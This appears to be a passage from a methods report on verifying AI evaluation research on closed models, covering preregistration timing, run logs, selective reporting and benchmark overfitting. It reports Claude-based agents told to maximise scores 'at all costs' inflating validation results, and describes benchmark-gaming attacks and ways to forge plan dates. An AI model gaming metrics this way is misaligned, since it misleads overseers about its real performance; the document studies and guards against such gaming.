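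Medical research and AI research differ most in their outputs. OpenSAFELY's *Permitted Outputs Policy* allows only aggregated data to leave the platform, and researchers often make even those figures less precise. Green and colleagues, for example, reported any number of patients from 0 to 7 as "<8" and rounded the rest to the nearest ten. Medical findings can still be reported this way because they are about groups, but many findings about AI models depend on what a model wrote in a particular conversation. A table might report that 37% of answers were deceptive, but a peer who doubts the grading needs to read the answers.

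Checking transcripts before release would also take far more judgement than rounding small numbers in a table. A host could release only tables, as OpenSAFELY does, and let only an auditor read the transcripts, under one of the sealed arrangements described earlier.

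## Can a log prove that the plan came before the results?

OpenSAFELY's log shows that the sotrovimab team added 13 outcomes after a first successful run, but not whether the team had planned them all along. Preregistration is meant to settle such questions, because a registry keeps a dated copy of the plan that the team can't change.

The date on a log entry shows only that the plan existed by then. That is enough if the data didn't exist yet, because nobody could have seen the results. But researchers who already had the data, or a model they could query, may have done the whole study before writing the plan.

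A researcher can finish an experiment, write an introduction that predicts the outcome, and then register it. *How to Crack Pre-registration* (Yamada, 2018) calls this PARKing, short for "pre-registering after the results are known". Sharing the data files doesn't expose it, because anyone can give a file a false date by resetting the computer's clock. Yamada concluded that journals had no way to detect it. PARKing is also less risky than inventing data, since the results are real and only the order of events is false.

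Some researchers register late without hiding it. *Protecting against researcher bias in secondary data analysis* (Baldwin, Pingault and colleagues, 2022) cites a check of 323 clinical trials published in leading medical journals in 2008, which found that researchers had registered 45 of them after the study was complete. Such a check relies on the stated dates, so it would miss anyone who gave false ones.

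Even honest authors use "preregistration" loosely. Mayo‐Wilson, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent and precise description of research outputs*, find that its timing is often unclear and suggest stating it relative to a study's key activities. A log of the research environment could record when those activities happened.

### Checking out data like a library book

Scott and Kline (2019), in *Enabling Confirmatory Secondary Data Analysis by Logging Data Checkout*, proposed that whoever looks after a dataset should record each time a researcher takes a copy, as a library records loans. If a registry received a plan on 1 May and the researcher checked out the data on 10 May, they can show that the plan came first by using two records that other people keep.

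Baldwin and colleagues say a data checkout system would need to record who accessed which data and when. The preregistration would then link to every co-author's checkout history. Kirtley, Lafit and colleagues (2020) present a working version in *Establishing a low-threshold data checkout system using REDCap*. Researchers submit an abstract and a list of the variables they want, and a data manager releases a custom dataset with a dated receipt. Someone who has already studied sleep in a large survey could use these records to show that they never received the survey's data on diet.

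Checkout records cover only access to the data, but Baldwin and colleagues point out that researchers can also be biased by reading other people's papers about the same dataset. Many datasets have no electronic access records, so authors have to certify their own history and readers have to trust them.

How much earlier access matters is also debatable. Mertens and Krypotos (2019), in *Preregistration of Analyses of Preexisting Data*, take the strict view that work is exploratory if the researchers have already analysed even one relevant variable. Such work can suggest a hypothesis but not properly test it. Baldwin and colleagues think a late plan probably still restrains researchers, but warn that it can also make weak claims look more credible than they are.

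Data managers could also refuse full access until a plan exists. *Reducing bias in secondary data analysis* (Thibault, Kovacs and colleagues, 2023) proposes first giving a team a random subset of the data, such as 1,000 of 10,000 participants. The team writes its analysis script using the subset, registers the script publicly, and only then gets the rest. A script leaves less room for reinterpretation than a written plan. In a survey of researchers who had applied to use a large British health study, 55% wanted the study to try this and 10% did not, but 26% said requiring it would make them less willing to use the data. Only 9% of those invited completed the survey, so supporters may be overrepresented.

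### From datasets to model weights

Checkout logging should suit closed weights better than most datasets, because the host already controls access. The log of a simple study might look like this:

```
entry 101   plan registered       hash of plan and analysis script
entry 102   first access          researcher A, hash of weights
entry 118   first run starts      hash of plan, hash of weights
entry 119   first run ends        hash of outputs
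entry 124   first output viewed   researcher A
```

The earlier the plan appears in the log, the more a peer can conclude. A plan logged before the first access can't draw on anything the team learned from these weights in the environment. If the plan comes after the first access but before the first run, the team may have explored the environment but had no results. If it comes after the first run but before anyone viewed an output, results existed, and the peer has to trust that the log recorded every viewing. A progress bar with a running score would reveal results before anyone opened a file, so the log should count any displayed score as a viewed output.

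Earlier access also matters less for a model than for a dataset, because a model produces new answers for each new prompt, while a dataset's answers are fixed. A team that spent a month testing a model's arithmetic hasn't learned much about whether it deceives users, so it would be harsh to rule out the team's next study because of that earlier access. The log could show when the team first ran prompts of the relevant kind, although prompts are harder to sort into kinds than survey variables are.

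Until witnesses countersign a tree head, the host can reorder or remove recent entries. The gateway should therefore unlock the weights only after witnesses have countersigned a head that includes the plan.

A run record that contains the plan's hash must date from after the plan, because nobody can know the hash before the plan exists. The team could also derive the run's random seed from the hash, so that the outputs depend on the plan. A peer would then know that this run came after the plan, but not whether it was the team's first attempt.

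### Rules committed 18 seconds before launch

*Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (Bronder, 2026) used hashes in roughly this way. The study tested how much the design of an honesty test affects how honest a model appears. A language model played a text adventure and had to declare whether its quest was complete, while the game software held the correct answer. In one comparison, adding "incomplete" to the permitted verdicts reduced the games ending in a definite claim from 38 of 40 to 7 of 40.

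Bronder kept the decision rules in Git, and each run's log recorded the hash of the commit it used, with a "dirty" flag if there were uncommitted changes. Bronder committed the rules for the second series at 01:35:01 UTC on 9 July 2026. The main run launched 18 seconds later, and its log contains the matching hash and no dirty flag.

The short gap isn't suspicious, because a plan written 18 seconds before a run still came first, as much as one written 18 days before. The plan should be judged by what the researcher had already seen. Bronder already had results from the first series, and the new set-up had passed a short trial.

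The evidence for other parts of the study is weaker, as Bronder discloses. The rules for the first series date from 8 July, when its run was already under way. Bronder drafted them before reading any samples, but the run's log can't confirm this because it doesn't record who viewed what. A side experiment in the second series has the dirty flag. Bronder thinks the most likely cause was an unfinished analysis script, and a hash of the changed files would have let a peer check this. The rules for the second series were fixed before the run, but the analysis script that applied them was not.

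Bronder argues that forging the order would mean fabricating runs that took hours and used millions of tokens. This seems too strong, because the version hash is only a short text in a file on the researcher's own computer. Someone could do a real run, write the rules afterwards and edit the hash before publishing anything. Git also lets users choose the date on a commit. There is no sign that Bronder did any of this. The next series will use a registry and cryptographic timestamps.

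One result suggests that the plans were genuine. In a later experiment, Bronder predicted how the narrator's style would affect the model's claims, and reported that the data contradicted the prediction. Someone inventing a plan afterwards would probably have chosen a prediction that came true.

### A broken embargo

*What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (Marincat, 2026) tested whether limiting what each part of an AI system could read helped the system combine familiar operations in new ways. Marincat trained sixty small systems to do arithmetic, each with four parts that passed messages to one another. Marincat froze 38 files of code and rules, and Software Heritage, an outside archive, copied them before Marincat drew the random seed that generated the tasks.

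The outside copy is better evidence than a date in the researcher's own repository, but readers still have to trust that Marincat hadn't privately tried some seeds beforehand. Basing the seed on a public random number generated after the freeze, such as a lottery result, would remove most of that worry.

The plan also included an embargo on running the main tests until all sixty systems had finished training. But the software tested each system as soon as it was ready. File times show that 59 of the 60 evaluations took place before the last system finished training, which Marincat disclosed. Someone had inspected summaries of the results before the final analysis, which could in principle have tempted a researcher to stop early or adjust a rule. Marincat reports no such change.

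There was, however, one late correction. A file of expected test sizes gave 1,224 cases for one test, while the frozen evaluation code produced 2,448, so the software refused to compile the results. The file had assumed two versions of each question instead of four:

12 × 3 × 17 × 4 = 2,448

Marincat deposited a corrected file, and the final analysis began 33 seconds later. The timing can't show that the correction was innocent, because the results were already known. The arithmetic is more convincing, because the frozen specification gives 2,448 regardless of the results, and the wrong number had not been used in the scoring.

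The early look probably didn't produce the main finding either. In all twelve matched pairs, the system with restricted reading did better on the harder test by at least 39 percentage points, and the plan required only 20. With a narrower margin, the broken embargo would be a much more serious problem. In a weight-holding environment, the gateway could enforce an embargo by sealing all outputs until the last run ended.

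### Plans for models that aren't out yet

Researchers often use language models to label data, and they can keep changing the prompt until the labels support the finding they want. This is a form of p-hacking, adjusting an analysis until it gives a statistically significant result. Ordinary preregistration does little to stop it, because the researcher can try many prompts before registering one. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) suggest that researchers register the full procedure and a rule for which future models qualify, then run the study on the first qualifying model released afterwards.

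The tests used two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, and any configuration that labelled at least 3% as AI counted as a successful hack. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries and said which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer calories in about 50% of pairs, and a result of 53% counted as a hack.

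Thomas and colleagues tried 11 configurations of prompts and settings on 14 existing models. They registered their protocol on 25 March 2026 and later tested six newer models. They then counted how often a configuration that hacked one model failed on the next:

| | Hacks that failed on the next model | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews, all 20 models | 17 of 23 | 73.9% |
| Food diaries, all 20 models | 32 of 44 | 72.7% |
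| Preregistered test on Grok 4.20, both tasks | 6 of 7 | 85.7% |

The preregistered test gives the strongest evidence about whether the plan came before the results, but it is the weakest statistically because it has only seven cases. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 97%, using the Wilson method that the paper uses for the other two rates.

The seven cases also depend on GPT 5.4, the last model released before the registration. It wasn't on the registered list of pilot models, and Thomas and colleagues say they added it for completeness. If they had used the last listed model, GPT 5.3 Chat, their published results would have yielded five hacks, all of which failed on Grok 4.20. Adding GPT 5.4 didn't make the protocol look better, and a peer can check this because the registered plan listed the pilot models.

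The diary result calls for more caution because many of the "hacks" may have been luck. A model that guessed at random on 100 pairs would reach 53% about 31% of the time, so a lucky configuration would fail on its next try about 69% of the time, which is close to the observed 72.7%. The protocol would still be useful in such cases, because the researcher would have to be lucky twice.

Waiting for better models wouldn't by itself provide the same protection. Four of the six newer models could still be hacked by at least one of the 11 configurations, so a researcher free to search after the release would often have succeeded. Committing first adds a delay, with a median of about ten days in the period studied.

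When a host's staff or embedded evaluators study a closed model, their plan should be dated against the end of training rather than the release, because they can use the model long before it is released. Grok 4.20 came out six days after the registration, so its developer had presumably finished training it before the plan was registered. That doesn't matter for outside researchers who had no access. Plans by staff and embedded evaluators should name a model that hasn't finished training, and the host should log the hash of the weights as soon as training ends.

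### When the order is right and the inference is wrong

Suppose a peer finds entries in the order shown earlier, all under heads that witnesses signed at the time. The log proves that this exact plan existed before the logged run started, and that the recorded account opened no logged output before then. It suggests, but doesn't prove, that the authors didn't know what they would find. They may have learned it from pilots outside the environment, or in one of three ways that better log fields could expose:

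| Problem | Fields that could expose it |
|---|---|
| Several people share an account | Personal sign-in for each session, device used, overlapping sessions |
| A colleague had access earlier | Access history of every author and team member, listed by hash of the weights |
| The team registered many rival plans | Team and study number on every plan, total number of plans, the single plan each run serves |

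If researchers share an account, the log may record that researcher A first viewed an output on 10 May when the viewer was researcher B, who had already seen similar outputs under another login. Requiring each person to sign in with their own hardware key would make sharing harder, and simultaneous sessions in different cities would suggest it. The log would still not show whether B had seen outputs on A's screen.

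A colleague's earlier access is harder to handle because nobody has to break a rule. One of the host's staff might mention over lunch that the model tends to flatter users, and the visiting team then register that as its prediction. If the log lists everyone who used the same weights before the plan, a peer can at least see who could have passed on a result and ask the authors about it. The list has to include people who aren't authors, since a team could otherwise hide a colleague's access by leaving their name off the paper. It also has to cover earlier checkpoints, which have different hashes but may behave much the same.

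Rival plans exploit the fact that a registry doesn't usually limit how many a team can file. Yamada calls this overissuing. If a study has three yes-or-no outcomes, there are

2^3 = 8

possible sets of predictions. A team that registers all eight is certain to have one that is completely right, and can publish it as if it were the only one. With ten outcomes it would need 1,024 plans, which an AI agent could write quickly.

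Thomas and colleagues acknowledge this objection to their own protocol. They note that one registry, AsPredicted, blocks near-duplicate submissions, and that another, OSF, makes every registration public after an embargo. A check for duplicates would not work on sealed plans, because two copies of the same plan with different salts have unrelated hashes. The log should therefore publish the number of plans each team has filed, and an auditor should be able to open all of them.

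The best protection may be the entry that the gateway writes before each run, provided the entry names only one plan. The team would then have to choose among its eight plans before knowing the outcome. It could still repeat the run under each plan, but the log would then show eight runs, and a peer could ask about them.

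## Can a log expose unreported and cherry-picked runs?

A peer who knows from the log how many runs a team did can ask about the missing ones. A reader can also use that number to correct the published result, even if the missing runs stay sealed.

### Correcting for the number of runs

If a team runs 20 independent tests for effects that don't exist, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, the team has a 64% chance of getting at least one.

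Test scores have the same problem. Suppose a model's score follows a bell curve across runs, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 20 runs will on average be about 3.7 points above the true mean, although the model is no better.

| Number of runs | Chance of at least one false positive | Corrected threshold for each test | Average lead of the best score over the true mean |
|---|---|---|---|
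| 1 | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| 5 | 23% | 1% | 2.3 points |
| 20 | 64% | 0.25% | 3.7 points |
| 100 | 99% | 0.05% | 5.0 points |

The third column gives the Bonferroni-corrected threshold, which is the usual 5% divided by the number of tests. Using it keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. A result that would occur by luck only 1% of the time looks strong on its own, but luck alone will produce at least one result that strong in 20 tests 18% of the time.

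A reader can estimate the true mean by subtracting 3.7 points from the published best of 20 scores. If the log also contains the other 19, averaging all 20 is better. The average will typically be within half a point of the true mean, and the reader doesn't have to assume that the scores follow a bell curve.

Subtracting 3.7 points makes sense only if all 20 runs measured the same thing. If the team tried 20 different prompts and some work better than others, the best score is due partly to luck and partly to real differences between the prompts, so subtracting the full 3.7 points is too much.

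### When the runs are related

Both corrections also assume that the runs are independent, but teams often repeat nearly the same test. Twenty runs with the same prompts, settings and random seed may give identical answers, in which case they amount to one test. If the scores have a correlation of 0.75, the best of 20 leads by about 1.9 points instead of 3.7. The Bonferroni correction is still safe in such cases, but it is stricter than necessary and could lead a reader to dismiss a real finding.

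*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that models from realistic projects tend to make very similar predictions, so testing a hundred of them on the same questions is less risky than testing a hundred unrelated models. If a log includes outputs, a peer can measure this similarity by comparing two runs' answers question by question.

Runs can also be related because each one depends on the results of the last. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) contrasts an experimenter who designs many models and then tests them together with one who sees each result before designing the next model. The second experimenter's results are harder to correct. After ten yes-or-no results, the experimenter could have seen any of 2^10 = 1,024 sequences, each of which might lead to a different eleventh test. A correction for eleven tests may therefore be too lenient.

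Cherry-picking can make even random guesses look accurate. A researcher could submit thousands of sets of random guesses to a yes-or-no test, keep the sets that score above 50%, and combine them by majority vote. The combined guesses can score well above 50% on that test, but they will score about 50% on any other.

Researchers can avoid the problem by using fresh prompts, which are much easier to obtain than new data for a fixed dataset. If a team draws new prompts at random for each run, it can't have fitted its method to them, and an ordinary correction for the number of runs is enough. The hash of the data in each log entry shows whether the team reused its prompts.

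### A survey facility that kept every study

Selective reporting is hard to measure because few fields have a full list of the studies that researchers ran. Time-sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences (TESS) is an exception. This American programme runs survey experiments for researchers whose proposals pass peer review, and its records work much like a log.

Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, traced what happened to 221 TESS experiments. Researchers had published about 60% of the experiments with strong results, but only about 20% of those with null results, which gave no clear support for the hypothesis. They had not written up about 65% of the null results, so journals could not have rejected most of them, though journals may well prefer positive findings.

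In *Underreporting in Political Science Survey Experiments* (2015), the same researchers compared published TESS papers with the questionnaires behind them. About 30% of the papers left out experimental conditions, about 60% left out outcomes, and about 80% left out at least one condition or outcome. Some omissions were probably harmless, since journals limit the length of papers, but readers can't correct for outcomes they don't know about.

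The 2014 study found whole experiments missing, and a peer could discover these only by searching the log for studies without papers. Counting runs would not reveal the gaps that the 2015 study found inside published experiments, because an experiment with ten outcomes may be a single run in the log, and one script can contain a thousand tests. A peer therefore needs a list of conditions and measures as well as a list of runs.

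The researchers who used TESS knew it had a record of their experiments, and many still reported selectively. A record evidently isn't enough to prevent selective reporting if nobody routinely compares it with the papers.

### Meta's 27 private variants

The best-documented case of selective reporting in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into scores. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies tested several unreleased models there and published the score of only one. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

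Singh and colleagues had no log of the private tests, so they reconstructed one by collecting 5,864 contests between January and March 2025 and asking the models who had trained them. They counted 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4, and another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that process images. For 14 private models, the answers never identified the developer.

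The paper gives inconsistent figures for how much a company gains by choosing the best variant. Its summary of findings gives an increase in the best score of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in a simulation, but the main text and appendix give about 50 points from testing 20. The gain should grow with the number of variants, so these figures can't both be right.

Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. In Arena's own analysis, testing 50 models raised the best score by only about 11 points after 3,000 votes. That figure is plausible if the models are identical. By a formula in the paper's appendix, a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard deviation of about 6.3 points, so the best of 50 identical models should score about 14 points above their average.

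Variants that really differ are harder to judge. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operators, argues that choosing a truly better model isn't bias, and that helping companies do so is part of a benchmark's job. Suppose the true scores of 50 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, an illustrative value from the paper. The winner's score will then be about 47 points above the average variant's true score. About 43 of those points reflect a real difference, and the other 4 are luck.

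On those numbers, the winner's published score is close to accurate. But a reader comparing two companies would still want to know that one tried 50 versions and the other tried one. The winner may also be better only at pleasing the leaderboard's voters. When Singh and colleagues trained a model mostly on Arena data, it won 49.9% of comparisons on a test of Arena-style prompts, up from 23.5% without that data. Its score on the MMLU exam fell slightly. Arena objects that this test used an AI judge and 500 fixed questions, unlike the live site.

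Singh and colleagues also ran two small experiments on the live leaderboard. In the first, they submitted the same model twice. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of about 20 points either way, and Arena points out that the two ranges overlap. If these are 95% intervals, identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. In the second, they submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

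Arena says its rules on testing unreleased models have been public since March 2024 and that any company can submit as many variants as the site has room for. It also promised to mark a released model's score as "provisional" until the model has 2,000 new votes, if the company tested more than ten models in parallel before the release. Previously, votes from the testing period counted towards the 2,000 that a model needed for a published score, so some of the votes used to choose the best variant also contributed to its score.

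New votes remove most of the luck from the winner's score, but readers still won't know how many variants lost. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, complained that hiding the other scores denies the community information about how well companies are building models. Singh and colleagues recommend that the site permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, which would amount to a public log.

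### Does repeated testing do much harm?

Some of the best evidence that repeated testing can be fairly harmless comes from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. Kaggle divides each competition's test data into a public part and a private part. Competitors can submit repeatedly and see their public scores throughout, but the private scores, which decide the winner, stay hidden until the end.

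*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) used Kaggle's submission records to study 120 competitions. If competitors had been overfitting, or tailoring their models to quirks of the public data, public scores would have been well above private ones. For the most part they were not, even in a competition with 35,247 submissions. Among the top tenth of entries in another large competition, public scores were only about 1 percentage point too high.

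Five of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy had noticeably larger gaps, but all five had unusual test data. One had only 90 public test examples, and another hadn't divided its data randomly. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set that many people will reuse.

Reporting only the best of several equally good models inflates the score more when the test has fewer questions. If each model gets half its answers right on a test of 10,000 questions, the choice of questions typically moves a score by about half a point, and the best of 20 models would gain about 0.9 points. With 100 questions, the choice typically moves a score by 5 points, and the best of 20 would gain about 9. Safety evaluations are often small. The UK institute's cyber test, for example, consisted of 122 runs.

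Later studies have mostly been reassuring about ordinary practice. For *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models to measure the effect of choosing a model's training settings by its final test score, which textbooks forbid. Each choice was among 30 sets of settings. On one image benchmark, choosing by test score led to the same settings as the proper method nearly half the time. In 20 of the 24 comparisons in the main analysis, the average gain from using the test score was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

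Rankings hardly changed if every team broke the rule by tuning on the test. But a team that did so had an advantage over one that didn't, so readers need to know which teams did. Fregonara and colleagues encourage researchers to report such tuning openly.

*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined a related problem, in which researchers tune settings so heavily on validation data that performance on new data suffers. It found no sign of this in about 60% of tuning runs, but in a few of the others the effect was so severe that the default settings would have been better.

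AI agents that do research can behave well or badly depending on their instructions and access. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) gave eight machine learning tasks to agents based on Anthropic's Claude. When the agents saw only their scores on the validation data, their progress carried over to new data. The researchers then told agents to maximise the score "at all costs" and let them read the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on new data.

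Bertran and colleagues also found a way to detect inflated results. They gave a fresh agent a description of the method, at most 128 tokens long, and the training data but not the validation data. The agent failed to reproduce all 38 inflated results and 6 of the 64 others. A host could offer peers a similar check inside the environment that holds the model's weights, without exporting anything.

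Benchmarks that report many measures are more vulnerable to repeated submissions. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, calculated how large a test must be to stay accurate as submissions accumulate. With a single ranking, the size grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If users can weight many criteria as they like, it can grow with the square root of that number. For a million submissions, the logarithm is about 14 and the square root is 1,000.

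Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks with a version of the majority-vote trick. When the benchmark revealed only new records on a single overall score, the attacker took an undeserved first place in about 49% of trials. When the benchmark revealed scores on each task, this rose to 95%. These were deliberate attacks with thousands of submissions, and the researchers don't know how often the problem arises in ordinary development. But a safety study that measures deception, flattery and sabotage separately gives its authors many scores to choose from.

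Peers should therefore not treat a large number of runs as evidence of misconduct, especially if the test is large and the final figure comes from new data. However, Kaggle picks its winners with data that competitors could not adapt to, so its record is weak evidence about a team that tests 20 variants on 100 prompts and publishes the best result.

### Error budgets

Other methods limit the damage in advance by giving researchers a budget for errors. *The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) puts a program between the researcher and a hidden dataset. When the researcher asks how well an idea works, the program compares its results on the training data, which the researcher already has, and on the hidden data.

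If the answers from the training data and the hidden data roughly agree, the program returns the training answer, which reveals very little about the hidden data. If they disagree, it returns the hidden answer with some random noise added and reduces the budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. In one experiment, the data were random, so no method could truly do better than 50% accuracy. An ordinary hidden dataset gave an accuracy of 63% after the researchers had used it to choose variables, while the reusable version gave about 50%.

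Blum and Hardt's Ladder, also from 2015, uses a simpler rule. It releases a new score only when a submission clearly beats the best so far. Bertran and colleagues tested a stricter version that told their agents only whether each model was an improvement. These agents did at least as well on all eight tasks as agents that saw full scores. A gateway could enforce such a rule because every request already passes through it, but the rule wouldn't work for researchers who need to read a model's answers.

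When many teams reuse one dataset, they can share a budget. Thompson, Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Decay and the Problem of Sequential Analyses on Open Datasets*, discuss several ways to do this. In alpha spending, each new test might use half of what remains of the 5% allowance:

2.5% + 1.25% + 0.625% + ...

The total never exceeds 5%, but the tenth test has to meet a threshold of about 0.005%. Each test that earlier researchers run makes the threshold stricter for later ones. Alpha investing reduces this effect by returning some of the budget after each discovery. Both methods need an ordered record of every test that anyone has run on the data. Public datasets rarely have such a record, but a research log would provide it.

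*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* sets out the Discovery Certification Protocol, which is especially strict about unfinished audits. Every confirmatory audit that starts uses up error budget that the team allocated beforehand, even if nobody finishes it, so a team can't abandon an audit that is going badly and start again without using more of the budget. The researchers kept the development cases, which they used to design parts of the procedure, separate from the confirmatory runs.

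In one audit, 96 fresh AI agents tried to match an earlier agent's result without seeing the measurements it had used, and none succeeded. With an error allowance of 1%, the chance that a new attempt would succeed is at most

1 − 0.01^(1/96)

or 4.7%. Under the protocol, one success would have refuted the claim, so the conclusion depends on nobody having quietly dropped an attempt. In a later stage of the same audit, the analysis covered only 59 of 60 pairs of control runs, and the researchers recorded that stage as incomplete. They ran these audits themselves, without the independent authority that the protocol requires for a formal certificate.

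### Bugs, exploration and suppression

Counting every started run against a team is fair only if the team has already fixed its bugs. Research software crashes often. In the OpenSAFELY workspace described earlier, 14 requests failed, and there is no reason to suspect any of them. A paper that described every such run would be hard to read. But if a team can leave out any run it calls a bug, peers gain very little from the log.

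Suppressing a run means dropping it because of its result. A log can show what the team had seen when it dropped a run, but not its motives. If the run crashed before the model produced an answer, there was no result to hide. If the run finished but the team replaced it before anyone opened the output, the result probably didn't influence the decision. It is harder to judge a case where someone saw a disappointing score and then found a bug.

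Fixing a real bug can still bias a team's results if the team reruns only the tests whose results it disliked. Suppose a scoring script counts some refusals as lies, and the team notices only because one model looks surprisingly dishonest. The team fixes the script and reruns that test. If it doesn't also rerun the tests whose results it liked, any errors in those results will remain. The hash of the code in each log entry shows which runs used the corrected script, so a peer can ask the team to apply it to the rest.

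Peers can also compare the scores of the discarded runs with the rest. Suppose a team completes eight runs of the same test, discards three and publishes five. If the choice were unrelated to the scores, the chance of discarding the three lowest-scoring runs would be 1 in 56. An auditor who finds this pattern knows which runs to examine first, but the pattern doesn't prove suppression, because a bug can also lower a score.

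Exploration is easier to deal with. A team should be free to try 500 prompts, as long as it uses the results only to decide what to test properly. It can then log a plan and run one confirmatory test on new prompts. If there is no real effect, that test has a 5% chance of a false positive, whether the team explored five ideas or 500.

The number of confirmatory attempts therefore matters most. If the first attempt fails and the team goes back to exploring, later attempts should count too. After three attempts, the chance of at least one false positive is 14%. The weakness of this approach is that it takes time. A team that has the model for a week may never reach a confirmatory test, in which case it should present its findings as exploratory.

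### A proposed reconciliation table

Current reporting standards don't require authors to account for every run. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 100,000 published AI evaluation results. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. Their reporting system leaves pilot runs and commitments made before a run to other records, such as preregistrations.

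Medical journals use flow diagrams to show how many patients entered a trial, how many dropped out and how many the researchers analysed. A paper on a closed model could account for its runs in a similar way. The table below is a proposal, not an existing standard, and its numbers are invented.

| Runs in the log | Number | What the paper should say about them |
|---|---|---|
| Started for this study | 64 | First and last log entries, and the tree head used for the count |
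| Crashed before producing any output | 9 | Type of error, as recorded by the gateway |
| Labelled exploratory before they started | 21 | Which claims they suggested |
| Confirmatory, stopped early | 4 | Who stopped them, when, and what that person had seen |
| Confirmatory, finished but left out | 4 | The reason, the score, and whether anyone saw the score before deciding |
| Confirmatory, finished and reported | 26 | Which figure or table each one supports |

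The last five rows have to add up to the first. If the log shows study numbers, a peer can check the total of 64 even when the entries are sealed. An auditor would have to open some entries to check that the team put each run in the right row.

The paper should also repeat its main calculation with the four omitted runs included. If a reported deception rate of 37% falls to 36%, the omissions hardly matter, but if it falls to 25%, readers will want to look closely at why the runs were omitted.

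A second, shorter table should cover conditions and outcomes, because most TESS papers left these out. It would show whether the team planned, computed and reported each one. If a single run contains a search, the table should give the number of variants the script tried.

A team could still hide runs by putting them under another study number. The paper should therefore list the team's other studies of the same model, with the number of runs in each. It should also include the signed list of outside pilots described earlier.

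The gateway could fill in most of the first table automatically, but the team would have to write the reasons. Nobody seems to have tried this with a closed model. A sensible first test would be to have two people classify the same team's runs separately and see how often they agree on what was a bug.

None of this would reveal a study that never became a paper, which was the most common outcome for null results at TESS. To reveal such studies, the host would have to publish a list of all studies in the environment, with the number of runs in each and a link to any paper. A study with, say, 40 finished confirmatory runs and no paper after two years would be worth asking about. The list needn't include results, so the host could include even studies whose logs are sealed.

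## What does a complete log leave open about validity?

If a team's log is complete, independent witnesses have countersigned it, and the paper accounts for every run, peers know what the team did and what the model answered. But the paper will claim more than that, for example that a model lies to users 37% of the time, when the log contains 100 answers and a script that labelled 37 of them "deceptive". To accept the claim, a reader has to believe that the script would give similar labels tomorrow and that the labels pick out lies. The reader also has to believe that the model behaves the same way with real users, who may be using a different version, and that the result doesn't depend on these particular prompts.

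### A perfect record of an unreliable instrument

*Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) describes a project with nearly perfect records but very poor measurements. Zhu and Zhang wanted to find out whether a language model can tell, from part of another model's working, whether the final answer will be correct. Before testing this, they had to show that the observing model gave consistent readings. They fixed the required consistency in advance and recorded every request in an append-only log. After two preregistered campaigns and 52,988 attempted requests, the observer had failed to meet this requirement both times, so the original question remained untested.

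In the first campaign, GPT-4o mini wrote four worked solutions to each of 80 arithmetic problems. The observer, a Qwen model, saw some or all of the steps in a solution and chose between two labels, A and B, one meaning correct and the other incorrect. The researchers used the probabilities of the two labels to calculate the observer's estimate of how likely the solution was to be correct. They repeated a tenth of the measurements and compared how the two rounds ranked each set of solutions. A score of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The plan required a median score of at least 0.90, but the median was 0.400.

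In the second campaign, the observer ranked ten solutions at a time. At least 24 hours later, the researchers resent 100 of the ranking requests, unchanged, to the same model name. They required 99% of the new rankings to match the originals exactly, but only 78% did.

According to the records, every request in both of these runs received a valid reply on the first attempt, and the provider reported the same model name throughout. A peer who checked only these things would have approved both runs.

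The 52,988 attempts include 413 that failed in transmission and those from several runs that the researchers abandoned, so the total is not a sample size. The 0.400 figure comes from 31 sets of solutions, and the 78% from 100 repeated requests.

Zhu and Zhang found three causes: the observer favoured certain labels, many solutions gave it nothing to rank, and the servers returned different answers to identical requests.

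The label problem showed up in an early version of the first campaign. When the researchers swapped the meanings of A and B and repeated the measurements, the rankings tended to reverse, with a median correlation of −0.632. The choice of letter affected the reading about as much as the quality of the solution did. The researchers then asked every question both ways and averaged the answers, which removed most of this bias. The score of 0.400 comes from this improved version.

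It still failed because in about 84% of the problems, the four solutions were either all correct or all incorrect. In a typical set, the two closest solutions differed in probability by about 3 × 10^−10, while repeating a measurement changed the probability by about 0.0067, more than 20 million times as much. The probabilities were steady enough to pass a separate test, but they couldn't be used to rank the solutions. More measurements wouldn't have helped. The researchers simulated studies of up to 748,000 requests, 500 times at each of seven sizes, and none reached 0.90.

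The server problem is less intuitive, because the researchers had set the temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick the most likely next word fragment. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains how identical requests can still get different answers. A provider's server processes many customers' requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can affect the order in which the server adds numbers for each one. Because computers round as they go, a different order can change the last digits of the result. If two word fragments are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model picks and therefore everything after it. Recording the random seed doesn't solve the problem, because the seed controls only the deliberate randomness in choosing words.

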